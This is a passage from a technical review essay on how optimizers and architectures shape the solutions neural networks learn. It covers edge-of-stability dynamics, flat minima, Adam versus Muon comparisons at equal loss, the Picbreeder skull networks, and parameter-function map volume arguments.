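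They also derived central flows for momentum, Adam and AdamW. For Adam, the stability limit applies to the curvature after each weight has been rescaled by Adam's denominator, and equals $2(1+\beta_1)/\big((1-\beta_1)\eta\big)$, or $38/\eta$ at the default $\beta_1 = 0.9$. A direction in which the gradients are usually large can therefore have very high curvature before rescaling and still be stable for Adam.

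### Finite steps below the limit

Even when training is stable, finite steps bend its path slightly. In 2021, Barrett and Dherin argued that gradient descent follows infinitesimal steps on a modified loss,

$$L + \frac{\eta}{4}\,\|\nabla L\|^2$$

more closely than infinitesimal steps on $L$. On a quadratic with $\eta S = 0.5$, one step of gradient descent leaves 50% of the distance to the minimum. Over the same time, infinitesimal steps on $L$ would leave 61%, and on the modified loss 54%.

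The approximation fails at the edge of stability. With $\eta S = 2.2$, gradient descent increases the distance to the minimum by 20% per step, but the modified loss predicts that each step shrinks it to 1% of its previous value. Cohen and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern in networks, where the penalty slightly improved predictions in the stable regime but failed at the edge.

This penalty lowers the size of the gradient, which is zero at every solution. It can affect the path to a solution, but once training reaches one, it does not push training toward another. In the $uv$ model, it accounts for the factor $1-\eta^2(uv-1)^2$ while the steps are small. From (5, 0.21) with a step size of 0.01, that factor reduces $u^2-v^2$ by less than one part in a million before the error vanishes.

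### Noise in the labels and in the batches

Random label noise can move the weights even after the network has fitted the data. Suppose the target in the $uv$ model is randomly 0.5 or 1.5 at each step, and training starts with a step size of 0.1 at the stable solution (3, 0.33), where the weights would stay without noise. The squared error averages at least 0.25, so $u^2-v^2$ shrinks by at least 0.25% per step on average. After 2,000 steps, less than 1% of it is left, and the weights fluctuate around (1, 1), the flattest solution.

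Blanc and colleagues first analysed label noise near a solution. According to Arora and colleagues, a later analysis from 2021 showed that SGD with label noise approaches a stationary point of the loss plus a penalty that depends on the Hessian. The third-order term explains the form of this penalty. For small steps, label noise scatters the weights equally in every direction where the loss curves, so it lowers the Hessian's trace, the sum of its eigenvalues. Oscillation at the edge of stability acts only on the largest eigenvalues. In the $uv$ model, only one eigenvalue is nonzero at a solution, so the trace equals the largest eigenvalue.

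Noise from small batches is different because it can disappear. It does so when a network fits every example exactly under squared loss, since the gradient is then zero on every batch. Before that point, small batches make the stability limit stricter. Suppose a linear model is trained on two examples with inputs (5, 0) and (0, 5), and the loss is the average of ½ times each squared error. The sharpness of the full loss is 12.5, so full-batch gradient descent with $\eta = 0.1$ is stable. But the loss on either example alone has a curvature of 25 along its gradient, so each step of SGD with one example per batch multiplies that example's error by −1.5, and training diverges.

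Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, define a quantity that captures this. Batch Sharpness is the curvature of each batch's loss along that batch's own gradient $g_B$, averaged over batches:

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[g_B^\top H_B\, g_B\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\|g_B\|^2\right]}$$

Here $H_B$ is the Hessian of the batch's loss. In the example it is 25. In image classifiers trained with SGD, Batch Sharpness rose to $2/\eta$ and hovered there across different step sizes and batch sizes. The ordinary sharpness of the full loss settled at a lower level, which fell further as batches got smaller. Training with small batches therefore limits Batch Sharpness directly and ordinary sharpness only indirectly.

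SGD always oscillates to some degree, so a fluctuating loss doesn't prove that training has reached this limit. To tell whether noise or curvature causes the fluctuations, Andreyev and Beneventano suddenly increased the step size or reduced the batch size. If noise alone is the cause, the fluctuations grow a little and soon settle at their new size. If curvature is the cause, the weights leave the region and the loss surges. In their experiments, such surges occurred only after Batch Sharpness had reached $2/\eta$.

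### Is a flat solution a better one?

Researchers have long associated flat minima with good predictions on new data. Some measures related to sharpness predict how well networks generalize, and small batches, which lead to flatter solutions, often improve test accuracy. These findings are consistent with the idea that large steps and noise help by finding flat minima, but they don't establish it.

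The standard objection, which Dinh and colleagues raised in 2017, is that rescaling the weights can change the sharpness without changing the function. In a ReLU network, multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves every output the same. The $uv$ model has the same symmetry. At (5, 0.2) the sharpness is about twelve times as high as at (1, 1), but the two networks make the same prediction on every input, so the flatter one can't generalize better. Sharpness does affect how well a network tolerates errors in its weights, but that is a different property from accuracy on new data. For example, adding 0.1 to $v$ changes the output for the input 1 by 0.5 at (5, 0.2) and by only 0.1 at (1, 1).

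The objection has a limit, however, because rescaling can't lower the sharpness indefinitely. If the target in the $uv$ model is a positive number $p$, then $u^2+v^2$ is at least $2p$ at every solution. For $p = 12$, every solution has a sharpness of at least 24, and gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 can't settle at any of them. A large step size can therefore rule out entire functions as well as particular parameter settings for the same function. If several functions fit the data, this can change the predictions, but it improves them only if the functions with flat solutions are the right ones. Other researchers have responded to the objection by defining measures of sharpness that rescaling doesn't change.

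Greater confidence can also lower sharpness. For a linear classifier with logistic loss, doubling the weights from (1, 2) to (2, 4) leaves every classification unchanged but reduces the curvature contributed by the training input (1, 2) from about 0.033 to 0.0002. Cohen and colleagues attribute the late drop in sharpness under cross-entropy to this effect, and they explicitly make no claim that sharpness is connected to generalization.

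A comparison of Adam and Muon shows that a better solution need not be flatter. Stupariu and Manolache (2026), in *How the Optimizer Shapes Learned Solutions in Equivariant Neural Networks*, trained three networks on ModelNet40, a benchmark for classifying three-dimensional shapes given as sets of points. They tuned the step size and weight decay separately for each optimizer.

| Network | Accuracy, Adam | Accuracy, Muon | Sharpness, Adam | Sharpness, Muon |
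|---|---|---|---|---|
| EGNN | 76.9% | 82.1% | 27 | 129 |
| PointNet | 84.5% | 87.2% | 33 | 714 |
| DGCNN | 87.1% | 89.1% | 12 | 136 |

Muon's solutions were 5 to 22 times as sharp as Adam's and had a higher Hessian trace, yet they were more accurate in all three networks, and also on a corrupted version of the data. Plots of the loss around the solutions looked smoother for Muon despite its higher sharpness, so such plots can be misleading about curvature.

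The accuracies are averages over four runs, but each sharpness value comes from a single trained network, so the exact ratios are uncertain. Muon also did worse than Adam on one molecular benchmark and about as well on another. *Equivariance Breaks the Learning Rate* (2026) describes it as mostly unclear why the two optimizers behave differently on networks with built-in geometric symmetries. The experiment compares optimizers with different update rules, so it does not show whether the flatter of two solutions found by the same optimizer tends to be more accurate.

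## Do networks with equal loss differ inside because of the optimizer?

Stupariu and Manolache's Muon networks were sharper than their Adam networks, but they were also more accurate. Networks with different losses may differ inside only because one is further along in training. In the two-mode example, the effective rank under gradient descent rose from 1.03 at time 1 to 1.63 at time 5, with no change of optimizer.

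Researchers can attribute a difference in mechanism to the optimizer only if they compare networks with the same loss and tune each optimizer separately, because a step size that works well for Adam can make SGD train poorly. Random starting weights and data order also affect the network, so the difference between optimizers has to be larger than the difference between repeated runs of one optimizer. Researchers also have to measure the computation itself, for instance by altering part of the network and observing what it can no longer do.

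Comparing networks at equal loss can change which optimizer settings appear to matter. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Implicit Bias*, varied the exponent $p$ in a generalized Adam update, $\hat m/(\hat v+\varepsilon)^p$, which is close to momentum at $p=0$ and to Adam at $p=1/2$. If two weights have $\hat v$ of 1 and 0.0001, the gradient of the second counts 100 times as much as that of the first at $p=1/2$, 10 times as much at $p=1/4$ and equally at $p=0$. The step size scales both updates equally. In experiments on artificial data, most effects of the step size vanished when the networks were compared at equal training loss, but the effects of $p$ remained. However, the experiments measured how training distributes the error signal among the weights, not what the trained network computes.

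### Rank and width in transformers

Jha and Reagen (2026), in *Optimizer-Induced Spectral Scaling Laws*, trained GPT-2 models of about 160 million weights with feed-forward layers of eight different widths. They measured how many directions the activations in these layers use. Their soft rank is the effective rank, computed from the share $\lambda_i$ of the variance along each direction $i$. Their second measure is

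$$\text{hard rank} = \frac{1}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

Weak directions have little effect on the hard rank. If one direction has half the variance and 50 others share the rest equally, the soft rank is 14.1 and the hard rank is 3.9. If 100 directions share that second half instead, the soft rank rises to 20, but the hard rank rises only to 4.0.

Jha and Reagen fitted a power law in which rank is proportional to width to the power $\beta$. For the hard rank on rare tokens, $\beta$ was 0.44 with AdamW and 1.02 with Muon. Making the layer eight times as wide therefore multiplies the hard rank by about 2.5 with AdamW and by 8.3 with Muon. In models with 350 million weights, the exponents were 0.39 with AdamW and 1.13 with Muon.

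These networks did not have equal loss, as the table shows. Dion, an optimizer related to Muon, limits the rank of each update, here to a half or a sixteenth of the full rank.

| Optimizer | Steps | Perplexity, narrowest | Perplexity, widest | $\beta$, mid-frequency tokens | $\beta$, rare tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 6,000 | 38.2 | 32.4 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| AdamW | 12,000 | 34.3 | 28.3 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
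| Dion, 1/16 | 6,000 | 34.2 | 29.2 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Dion, 1/2 | 6,000 | 32.1 | 26.5 | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| Muon | 6,000 | 31.8 | 26.2 | 0.93 | 1.02 |

To match the losses, Jha and Reagen trained AdamW for twice as long and compared it with the most restricted version of Dion. The perplexities were then within about 3% of each other at every width, but the exponent over all tokens was 0.03 for AdamW and 0.50 for Dion. They conclude that networks with the same loss can still differ in geometry.

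On rare tokens, AdamW's exponent was slightly above Dion's at 6,000 steps and fell below it only during the next 6,000, so the gap could come from the extra training as much as from the optimizer. Muon and the less restricted Dion are easier to compare because they trained for equally long and their perplexities differ by at most 1.5% at any width. On mid-frequency tokens, Muon's exponent is still 0.93 and Dion's is 0.67. This is decent evidence that geometry can differ at nearly equal loss, although the tables don't report variation across random seeds.

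However, a spectrum is weak evidence about which algorithm a network uses. Suppose two ReLU units have uncorrelated activations of equal variance, so the hard rank is 2. The rescaling that changes sharpness without changing the function also changes rank. Scaling one unit up by a factor of 10 lowers the hard rank to 1.02. Rank can also reflect a real difference between networks that use the same algorithm. For example, a network that adds on a circle with three frequencies needs more directions than one that uses a single frequency.

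Networks with equal activation spectra can also differ inside. If a network's activations for "Tuesday" and "copper" were swapped, every singular value would stay the same, but the network would treat each word as the other. A spectrum measures how many directions the activations use, not what those directions represent or what later layers do with them.

### Equal error, different forecasts

The best-controlled comparison comes from finance. In *Same Error, Different Function*, Cortesi, Crippa and colleagues (2026) trained networks to forecast how much each S&P 500 stock's price would fluctuate the next day, given its fluctuations over the previous 100 days. They paired each of four architectures with SGD, Adam and Muon, tuned the step size and weight decay for each of the twelve pairs, and trained each pair 13 times. The test set had 564,795 observations.

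The average errors ranged from 0.575 to 0.591, where 1 is the error of always predicting the mean. A linear model with hand-picked averages had a lower error than every network, at 0.567. For 59 of the 66 pairs of combinations, Cortesi and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in error. The lack of a significant difference doesn't establish equality, so they also tested whether the errors were equal within a tolerance. At a tolerance of 0.005, 31 pairs passed.

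Networks with similar errors could make different forecasts. The table gives the typical distance between the forecasts of two networks, first for two runs of the same optimizer and then for one run of each optimizer. The ratio is the distance between optimizers divided by the average of the same-optimizer distances.

| Architecture | Two Adam runs | Two Muon runs | Adam and Muon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
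| Fully connected | 0.040 | 0.012 | 0.054 | 2.08 |
| Convolutional | 0.048 | 0.036 | 0.058 | 1.38 |
| LSTM (recurrent) | 0.048 | 0.052 | 0.069 | 1.39 |
| Transformer | 0.046 | 0.051 | 0.055 | 1.13 |

Much of the disagreement between Adam and Muon would thus also appear between two runs of either optimizer. To remove this run-to-run variation, Cortesi and colleagues trained every combination again from three shared starting points, with the batches in the same order. In eleven of twelve comparisons, the optimizers' forecasts were 1.3 to 7.8 times as far apart as those of repeated runs. The exception was Adam against Muon in the transformer, the pairing closest to language-model practice.

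The clearest case was the fully connected network trained with SGD and with Adam. Its typical error differed by at most 0.00002 between the two optimizers, but the forecasts were 0.059 apart. Such differences can affect decisions, as when Cortesi and colleagues used the forecasts to build portfolios and the amount of trading varied by up to 58% at similar risk-adjusted returns.

They also estimated how much each past day contributed to a forecast. LSTMs trained with Adam relied mainly on recent days, while those trained with Muon gave more weight to a band of days further back. This is closer to evidence about mechanism, but the method infers contributions from inputs and outputs. Networks with different contributions could still use the same mechanism, such as a weighted average of the past, and differ only in the weights. The study shows that the optimizer can change the learned function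 at equal test error, on a noisy task where many functions are about equally good.

### Robustness and transfer

*Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* compares networks after the same amount of training rather than at the same loss. The experiments cover two image classifiers trained on ImageNet and two GPT-2 models of 124 and 354 million weights, with three seeds and separate tuning of the step size and its schedule. They then test the image classifiers on images with 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur, and the language models on text with typing errors.

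Muon had the best average result for all four models, although SGD did slightly better on blurred and digitally distorted images in one classifier. In scores from a separately trained readout of the image transformer's last layer, the correct class led the highest-scoring wrong class by an average of 3.29 with Muon, 3.13 with Adam and 2.74 with SGD.

To test transfer, the researchers froze the image classifiers and trained only a new output layer to recognize satellite scenes, foods, flowers or cars. The features learned with Muon did as well as or better than the others on all four tasks. The researchers also fine-tuned the language models on three sets of instructions, using Adam in every case, so the optimizer differed only in pretraining. The models pretrained with Muon reached lower perplexity.

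This is useful for choosing an optimizer, but the experiments can't show whether the better transfer comes from learning a different kind of feature or from learning more in the same amount of training.

The paper's theorems do match the training loss, for a linear classifier. The classes form groups, as dog breeds do, and each input has a component of strength $a$ that the whole group shares and a component of strength $b$ that belongs to its class alone. Let $\rho$ be the strength with which the trained classifier separates groups, divided by the strength with which it separates classes within a group. With $n$ classes per group,

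$$\rho_{\text{Muon}} = \frac{\sqrt{a^2n+b^2}}{b}, \qquad \rho_{\text{Adam}} = 1+\frac{an}{b}$$

For $a=b=1$ and nine classes per group, $\rho$ is 3.2 with Muon and 10 with Adam. At equal loss, Muon's classifier therefore relies relatively more on the features that distinguish one breed from another, and it has a larger average margin and a higher effective rank. It differs from gradient descent's classifier in the same ways until the loss becomes extremely small. The proof assumes many groups and classes, and infinitesimal steps without momentum, which reduce Adam to sign descent. It shows which features each classifier uses, but the classifiers are linear, so they have no hidden computation in which the mechanisms could differ.

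### Choosing an optimizer for its solutions

Pascanu and colleagues want researchers to use such differences deliberately. They argue that the architecture determines which functions a network can represent, and the optimizer helps determine which of those it can reach in training. They conclude that developers should design optimizers for the solutions they produce, even if they are somewhat slower.

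One of their examples multiplies each weight's gradient by a power of the weight's own size. Small weights then barely move, so training relies on a few large ones. In the two-weight model, if both weights start at 0.01, the steps are infinitesimal, and each gradient is multiplied by the absolute value of its weight, the second weight grows at twice the percentage rate of the first. Training ends at about (0.16, 2.42), near the sparse solution (0, 2.5), even though the loss includes no penalty. Gradient descent from the same start ends close to (1, 2).

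This rule imitates an earlier method that achieved the same thing by rewriting each weight as a power of another number. Pascanu and colleagues accept that redesigning the model could often replace redesigning the optimizer, but they argue that the optimizer is sometimes the easier place to build in a preference, and that someone fine-tuning a large pretrained model can change its optimizer but usually not its architecture. They answer the objection that networks should learn everything from data by arguing that every training method already has biases, whether or not its designers chose them.

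Their own experiments are about forgetting. They trained a network with one hidden layer on three versions of MNIST in succession, each with the pixels in a different fixed order. They tuned SGD, AdamW and Shampoo separately and ran each ten times, using the same starting weights for all three optimizers. At the end of training, Shampoo's networks had the best average accuracy across the three versions, and their activations had a lower effective rank.

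In a second experiment, a network trained on the digits 0 and 1 for one epoch, then only on 2 and 3, and so on. With Adam, it ended up accurate only on the last pair, and lowering the step size didn't help. With Shampoo, it kept some accuracy on earlier pairs, and its features for different digits overlapped less.

Their explanation is that a gradient treats each weight separately. If several weights could each correct an error, gradient descent moves all of them, overshoots and has to come back, and these detours spread the representation over unnecessary directions. Shampoo accounts for how a change in one weight affects the gradients of others. The lower rank is consistent with this explanation, but the experiments don't test the cause. Training also stopped at each task's best test error instead of at a common loss.

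This result is hard to reconcile with the findings on Muon. Shampoo without its running averages makes the same update as Muon. Yet Shampoo's networks had a lower rank than AdamW's on MNIST, and Muon's had a higher rank than Adam's on ImageNet and on text. Both groups of researchers interpret their result as an advantage. Neither the direction of the effect nor its usefulness seems to carry over from one task to another.

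### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) shows a striking internal difference between networks with the same output. The networks take a pixel's coordinates and output its colour, so a single image shows a network's output for every pixel. Each hidden neuron's activity also forms an image, so the whole computation is visible.

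Some of these networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A visitor saw 15 images and chose the parents of the next generation. An algorithm called NEAT then mutated the networks that generated the chosen images, changing weights and sometimes adding neurons or connections. Nobody set a target, and one line of descent led to a picture of a skull.

Kumar and colleagues converted the skull network into an equivalent one with ordinary layers, randomized its weights, and trained it with SGD to reproduce the skull. The two networks produce images that look identical, but their neurons differ. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and different neurons correspond to the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. The SGD network's neurons show irregular patches, and symmetry appears only at the output.

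Kumar and colleagues then changed one weight at a time. In the bred network, one weight opened and closed the mouth and another made an eye wink. In the SGD network, changing a weight distorted the skull in ways that didn't correspond to meaningful features. They call the SGD network's representation fractured, because separate parts of the network handle the two sides of the skull, and entangled, because features that should be independent affect one another. Networks can use rotated coordinates, so the researchers also examined the SGD network in another set of axes and moved its weights in random directions, but the disorder remained. Two other Picbreeder images gave similar results.

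This evidence concerns mechanism because it comes from examining the networks' internals and intervening on them. But the two networks differ in much more than their optimizers.

Part of the difference comes from the wiring. The bred network had few connections, while in the layered copy SGD could use every possible connection between neighbouring layers. Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, kept the bred wiring, drew new random values for the remaining weights and trained them with Adam. With suitable settings, many neurons became symmetric, although the features were less cleanly separated than in the original. A gradient-based optimizer can therefore recover some of the order when given the same wiring.

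Do and colleagues also compared Adam with Muon on networks whose redundant neurons they had pruned. They scored each network by the share of its weights that could change slightly while an image-recognition model still identified the object. Muon's networks scored higher, but they also reached a lower training loss, so this comparison can't isolate the optimizer's effect either.

Evolution doesn't guarantee an orderly network. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2011 experiment in which Woolley and Stanley used NEAT to reproduce Picbreeder images as fixed targets. The resulting networks had considerably more neurons and connections than the networks that originally produced the images. Size is only an indirect sign of fracture, but the result suggests that a fixed target matters more than whether the search uses gradients.

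Gradient descent does not make fracture inevitable either. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) trained a second network to compress and reconstruct the activations of the first, and added the reconstruction error to the first network's loss. The first network then produced a nearly identical picture of a butterfly, and its neurons were visibly more regular. But the improvement came from this explicit penalty, not from an implicit bias of the optimizer.

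The remaining possible explanation is the networks' history. Among the skull's ancestors, symmetry appeared long before anything resembled a skull, followed by a face with eyes and a mouth. Later networks inherited both. The SGD network was trained directly on the finished image, and nothing in that training required it to learn symmetry first. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) describes a rerun of Picbreeder in which a vision-language model chose the images. Changing single weights in one of its skull networks altered the image fairly smoothly, but no weight controlled just the mouth or the eyes. By this test, the network falls between the two original skull networks, but its image was cruder, so its output doesn't match theirs.

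One could test the effect of training history directly by training two networks with SGD, one on the skull's ancestors in order and the other on the skull alone. If only the first developed symmetric neurons, the order of learning would explain the difference, since both networks used the same optimizer.

### How often does the mechanism differ?

None of these comparisons shows that the optimizer alone changed the mechanism in a nonlinear network at equal loss. Cortesi and colleagues come closest to isolating the optimizer, but they measure the functions that networks compute rather than their mechanisms. Jha and Reagen measure geometry, which also doesn't establish a difference in mechanism. Kumar and colleagues do demonstrate a different mechanism, but they change the whole course of learning along with the update rule.

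The clearest evidence that the optimizer makes a difference is still the small routing task, where the network learned a shared code when trained with SGD but not with spectral descent. However, that network was linear. On modular addition, Sager and colleagues found that networks learned the same algorithm under every learning rule that generalized.

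## How much of the choice belongs to the architecture?

If every learning rule that generalizes arrives at the same algorithm for modular addition, the choice of rule may explain little about why networks learn that algorithm. Some researchers argue similarly about neural networks in general: most weight settings that fit the training data compute simple functions, so almost any search that finds a fit would find a simple one. The simplicity would then come from the architecture, which determines how weights turn into functions, and the optimizer would just be a fast way to find a fit.

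This can be reconciled with Vardi's remark that most solutions that fit the training data do badly on new data, if "solutions" means functions rather than weight settings. Nearly all the functions that fit a training set may do badly on new data, but a randomly chosen weight setting that fits can still do well if each good function corresponds to far more settings than each bad one.

### Counting weight settings

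The parameter-function map takes each setting of the weights to the function the network computes. In the two-weight model this map is one-to-one, so it doesn't make any function more likely than another. If we draw both weights at random between −10 and 10 and keep only the pairs that fit the training example almost exactly, the first weight is equally likely to lie anywhere between −10 and 10, and so is the prediction for the new input (1, 0). Any preference in this model must come from the optimizer and its starting point.

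A hidden layer changes this. Take a network with two inputs, each 0 or 1, and two ReLU units. Each unit has two incoming weights and one outgoing weight, and every weight is −1, 0 or 1, giving 729 possible settings. A positive output counts as yes, and any other output counts as no. In the training data, (0, 0) is labeled no, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are labeled yes, and (1, 1) is absent. Two functions fit these data: "at least one input is 1" and "exactly one input is 1".

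Of the 729 settings, 51 fit the training data. Of these, 49 compute "at least one" and 2 compute "exactly one", so a learner that tried settings at random until one fit would end up with "at least one" 96% of the time. A single unit can compute that function if all three of its weights are 1. The other unit can then have any of the 17 settings, out of 27, that make its contribution zero. Since either unit can be the one that computes the function, this gives 34 settings, and another 15 use both units. "Exactly one" needs both units, one for the positive part of $x_1-x_2$ and the other for the positive part of $x_2-x_1$, which leaves no weight free.

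### Random sampling against training

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, did this kind of counting on a larger network. It had seven yes-or-no inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU neurons and one output. Its 128 possible inputs allow $2^{128}$, or about $3\times10^{38}$, possible functions, almost all of which the network can compute. If all these functions were equally likely, random sampling would practically never produce the same one twice. But in samples of up to ten billion random weight settings, the $r$-th most common function had a probability of about $1/(88.7\,r)$, or about 1.1% for the most common one. The common functions were all simple by a measure based on data compression.

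They then trained the same network with Adam and another variant of SGD. Both found individual functions about as often as random sampling would, with some scatter. Plain SGD never reached zero error on the task, so they left it out of the comparison.

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues made the comparison on real data in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020). They used SGD a million times to train a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU units to tell even from odd digits, using 10,000 MNIST images. They defined a network's function as the labels it gives to 100 test images, which allows about $10^{30}$ functions. It was impossible to guess weights until a network labeled all 10,000 training images correctly, so they estimated the result with a Gaussian process, a mathematical model that matches random networks exactly in the limit of infinite width.

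The same few dozen functions made up 90% of the outcomes under both methods. The average test error was 1.88% with SGD and 1.61% with sampling. Convolutional and recurrent networks gave broadly similar results, as did Adam and three related optimizers. Mingard and colleagues concluded that the parameter-function map is the main reason networks generalize at all, and that the optimizer has only second-order effects.

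Those effects aren't small when measured by error, however. With Adam, raising the batch size from 32 to 512 increased the test error from 1.13% to 2.67%. The agreement also needs clean labels. With 20% of the training labels randomized, the functions that both methods found covered 99.3% of the sampled outcomes but only 24.3% of the trained ones. The trained networks' error was 13.4%, compared with 5.8% for sampling.

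### Training by guessing

Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, trained networks without gradients. Their guess-and-check method redraws all the weights at random until the network classifies every training example correctly. On very small training sets, its test accuracy was comparable to SGD's. The method can't handle much larger training sets, because an unbiased guess gets 16 yes-or-no labels right once in 65,536 tries, and 32 labels once in about four billion.

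In *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, Peleg and Hein (2024) repeated the experiment with LeNet, a small convolutional network, on 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. They produced 2,000 networks for each method and initialization.

| Method | Accuracy, weights drawn between −1 and 1 | Accuracy, standard initialization |
|---|---|---|
| Guess-and-check | 82.8% | about the same |
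| SGD | 83.6% | 96.3% |

Chiang and colleagues had used the initialization in the first column, whose weights are so large that the network's scores are already large by the time it fits the training data. The loss and its gradient then almost vanish, and SGD practically stops while its margin is still small. Guess-and-check doesn't have this problem, because rescaling a layer of this ReLU network doesn't change its classifications. The apparent tie therefore came from comparing guess-and-check with SGD that had practically stopped too early.

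Peleg and Hein also varied the networks' width and depth. Extra width improved the networks trained with SGD but did little for the random ones, so Peleg and Hein credit that improvement to SGD. Extra depth hurt both kinds of network, which they attribute to the architecture.

The results guessing does achieve seem to come from how weights map to functions. *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* attributes them to the loss landscape, but *Neural Redshift* (2024) reports that they still hold when squared error replaces cross-entropy. They disappear with an architecture designed to have no bias toward simple functions.

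### Larger training sets

Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, studied random fits to 600 images using convolutional networks with roughly 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each either +1 or −1. They used the Wang–Landau algorithm from statistical physics to estimate how many weight settings reach each combination of training and test accuracy. The algorithm moves randomly through the weight settings and penalizes each combination of accuracies it visits. Once it visits all the combinations about equally often, the accumulated penalties indicate how common each one is. The longest run took 645 hours.

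The table gives test accuracies for the smallest network. Each training step used all the images, with a version of Adam adapted to binary weights. Fashion-MNIST is a set of small images of clothing.

| Training images | MNIST, typical random fit | MNIST, trained | Fashion-MNIST, typical random fit | Fashion-MNIST, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
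| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

The advantage of training falls from 30 to 13.5 percentage points on MNIST and from 27 to 9 on Fashion-MNIST. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimizer matters most when data are scarce and that the architecture matters more as data accumulate. This is less clear when errors are compared as a ratio. On MNIST, the typical random fit made 1.7 times as many errors as the trained network with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600, so the optimizer's relative advantage grew. On Fashion-MNIST, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4.

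Pakman and colleagues also describe experiments that Yang and colleagues published in 2026, which used larger training sets and a different sampling method. In many of those networks, the typical fit generalized about as well as SGD's solution or better, although in one example it generalized worse once the network was wide enough.

There is now also a theorem about guessing with real-valued weights. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, consider a ReLU network of width $W$ and depth $D$, drawn uniformly from all the settings within a fixed range that fit $n$ training examples. If a smaller network of width $w$ and depth $d$ explains the data, the probability of a wrong prediction on a new input is at most of order

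$$\frac{w\,d\,W D}{n}$$

up to logarithmic factors and the numbers of inputs and outputs. Doubling the width $W$ roughly quadruples the number of weights but only doubles this bound. The reason is the one from the counting example: a small network fits inside a large one in an enormous number of ways.

Madhow and Wang point out that such a learner is infeasible to run. An upper bound on its errors also doesn't show that it would match SGD. If a fraction $\epsilon$ of the labels is corrupted, the bound for suitably deep networks of width $W$ becomes about $W\epsilon$. At a width of 1,000, that is uninformative unless fewer than one label in a thousand is wrong.

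### Removing only the noise

Full-batch training is a milder control, since it keeps the gradients and removes only the random choice of examples. Peleg and Hein cite a 2022 experiment by Geiping and colleagues in which full-batch gradient descent performed about as well as SGD when explicit regularization was added. Random batches are therefore not necessary, though the regularization may have had the same effect as their noise.

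Pakman and colleagues ran both full-batch and mini-batch training, without such a substitute. Full-batch training had the higher average test accuracy in 16 of 18 cases, across three architectures, two data sets and three training set sizes. At least on these small networks, batch noise wasn't the source of training's advantage over random sampling.

Neither experiment counts against implicit bias in general, because most of the theorems about it assume full batches in the first place.

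### Same outputs, different routes

The sampling studies compare networks by their outputs, so they don't distinguish between mechanisms that produce the same outputs. In the counting example, some of the 49 settings that compute "at least one" use a single unit that adds both inputs, while others pass each input through its own unit. A sampling study would count both kinds as the same function. Mingard and colleagues group networks even more coarsely, counting any two that agree on 100 test images as the same function.

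One could extend the volume argument to mechanisms by counting how many weight settings implement each one. But in the small routing task, SGD and spectral descent fit the same data with the same architecture and reached different mechanisms, so the architecture can't fully explain which mechanism a network learns.

Volume also may not predict what training can reach. The forum post *a few thoughts on hyperparams for a better learning theory* illustrates this with a landscape that has two craters of the same shape, only one of which has a valley leading into it. The craters look identical from the bottom, but far more starting points lead to the one with the valley. Similarly, training finds structures it can build in small steps that each lower the loss.

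The post cites a result that, in a simplified setting, the difficulty of learning a function depends on the largest number of new inputs the network must add in one step. Suppose each input is +1 or −1 at random. To learn the product $x_1x_2x_3$, a network has to combine three inputs at once, because no single input or pair carries any information about the answer. The function $x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3$ has a longer formula but is easier to learn, because $x_1$ is useful alone and each later term adds only one input.

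Mingard and colleagues offer evidence from biology for the other side. Evolution also proceeds in small steps, yet the RNA shapes found in nature are largely the ones that random sequences produce most often. In a reply quoted with the forum post, Simon Pepin Lehalleur takes the post to mean that the path matters a lot for the weights but very little for the function. If that is right, sampling could predict a network's outputs well without predicting how it computes them.

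### An experiment to divide the credit

In Peleg and Hein's table, the effects of the optimizer and the initialization depend on each other. Replacing guessing with SGD adds about 13 percentage points with the standard initialization but less than one point with the large weights. Changing one factor at a time from a single baseline can therefore mislead.

A factorial experiment would vary architecture, initialization, data order and optimizer in every combination. The routing task would suit it, because the shared code is easy to recognize. One could train 300 small networks, using two architectures (with and without ReLU units in the hidden layer), two initialization scales with five random starts each, five orders of the training data, and three optimizers (SGD, Adam and Muon). All would stop at the same training loss, and every optimizer would use the same starts and data orders.

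To measure the mechanism, researchers would remove the hidden directions that one input source uses and check whether the network can still use the other sources. If the sources share a code, it should lose those too. If the architecture determines the mechanism, the result should change with the architecture and hardly with anything else. Networks sampled at random from those with equally low loss would provide a baseline without an optimizer, though such sampling may be feasible only for a smaller version of the task.

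Researchers have carried out parts of this design. Peleg and Hein varied width, depth and initialization for both guessing and SGD. Pakman and colleagues compared three architectures under random sampling, full-batch training and small batches. Mingard and colleagues compared several architectures and optimizers with sampling, and Cortesi and colleagues crossed four architectures with three optimizers, partly with shared starting points and data orders. None of these four studies isolates the effect of data order, and all four evaluate networks by their outputs. Dragutinović and Ranganath looked inside the routing network, but they compared optimizers in a single linear architecture.

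## When is a learned mechanism adaptive, and when incidental?

An experiment that separated the effects of architecture and optimizer would show what leads a network to learn one mechanism rather than another, but not whether the network has that mechanism because it lowers the loss. Philosophers of biology have worked out fairly precisely what the analogous question means for organs.

### What is an organ for?

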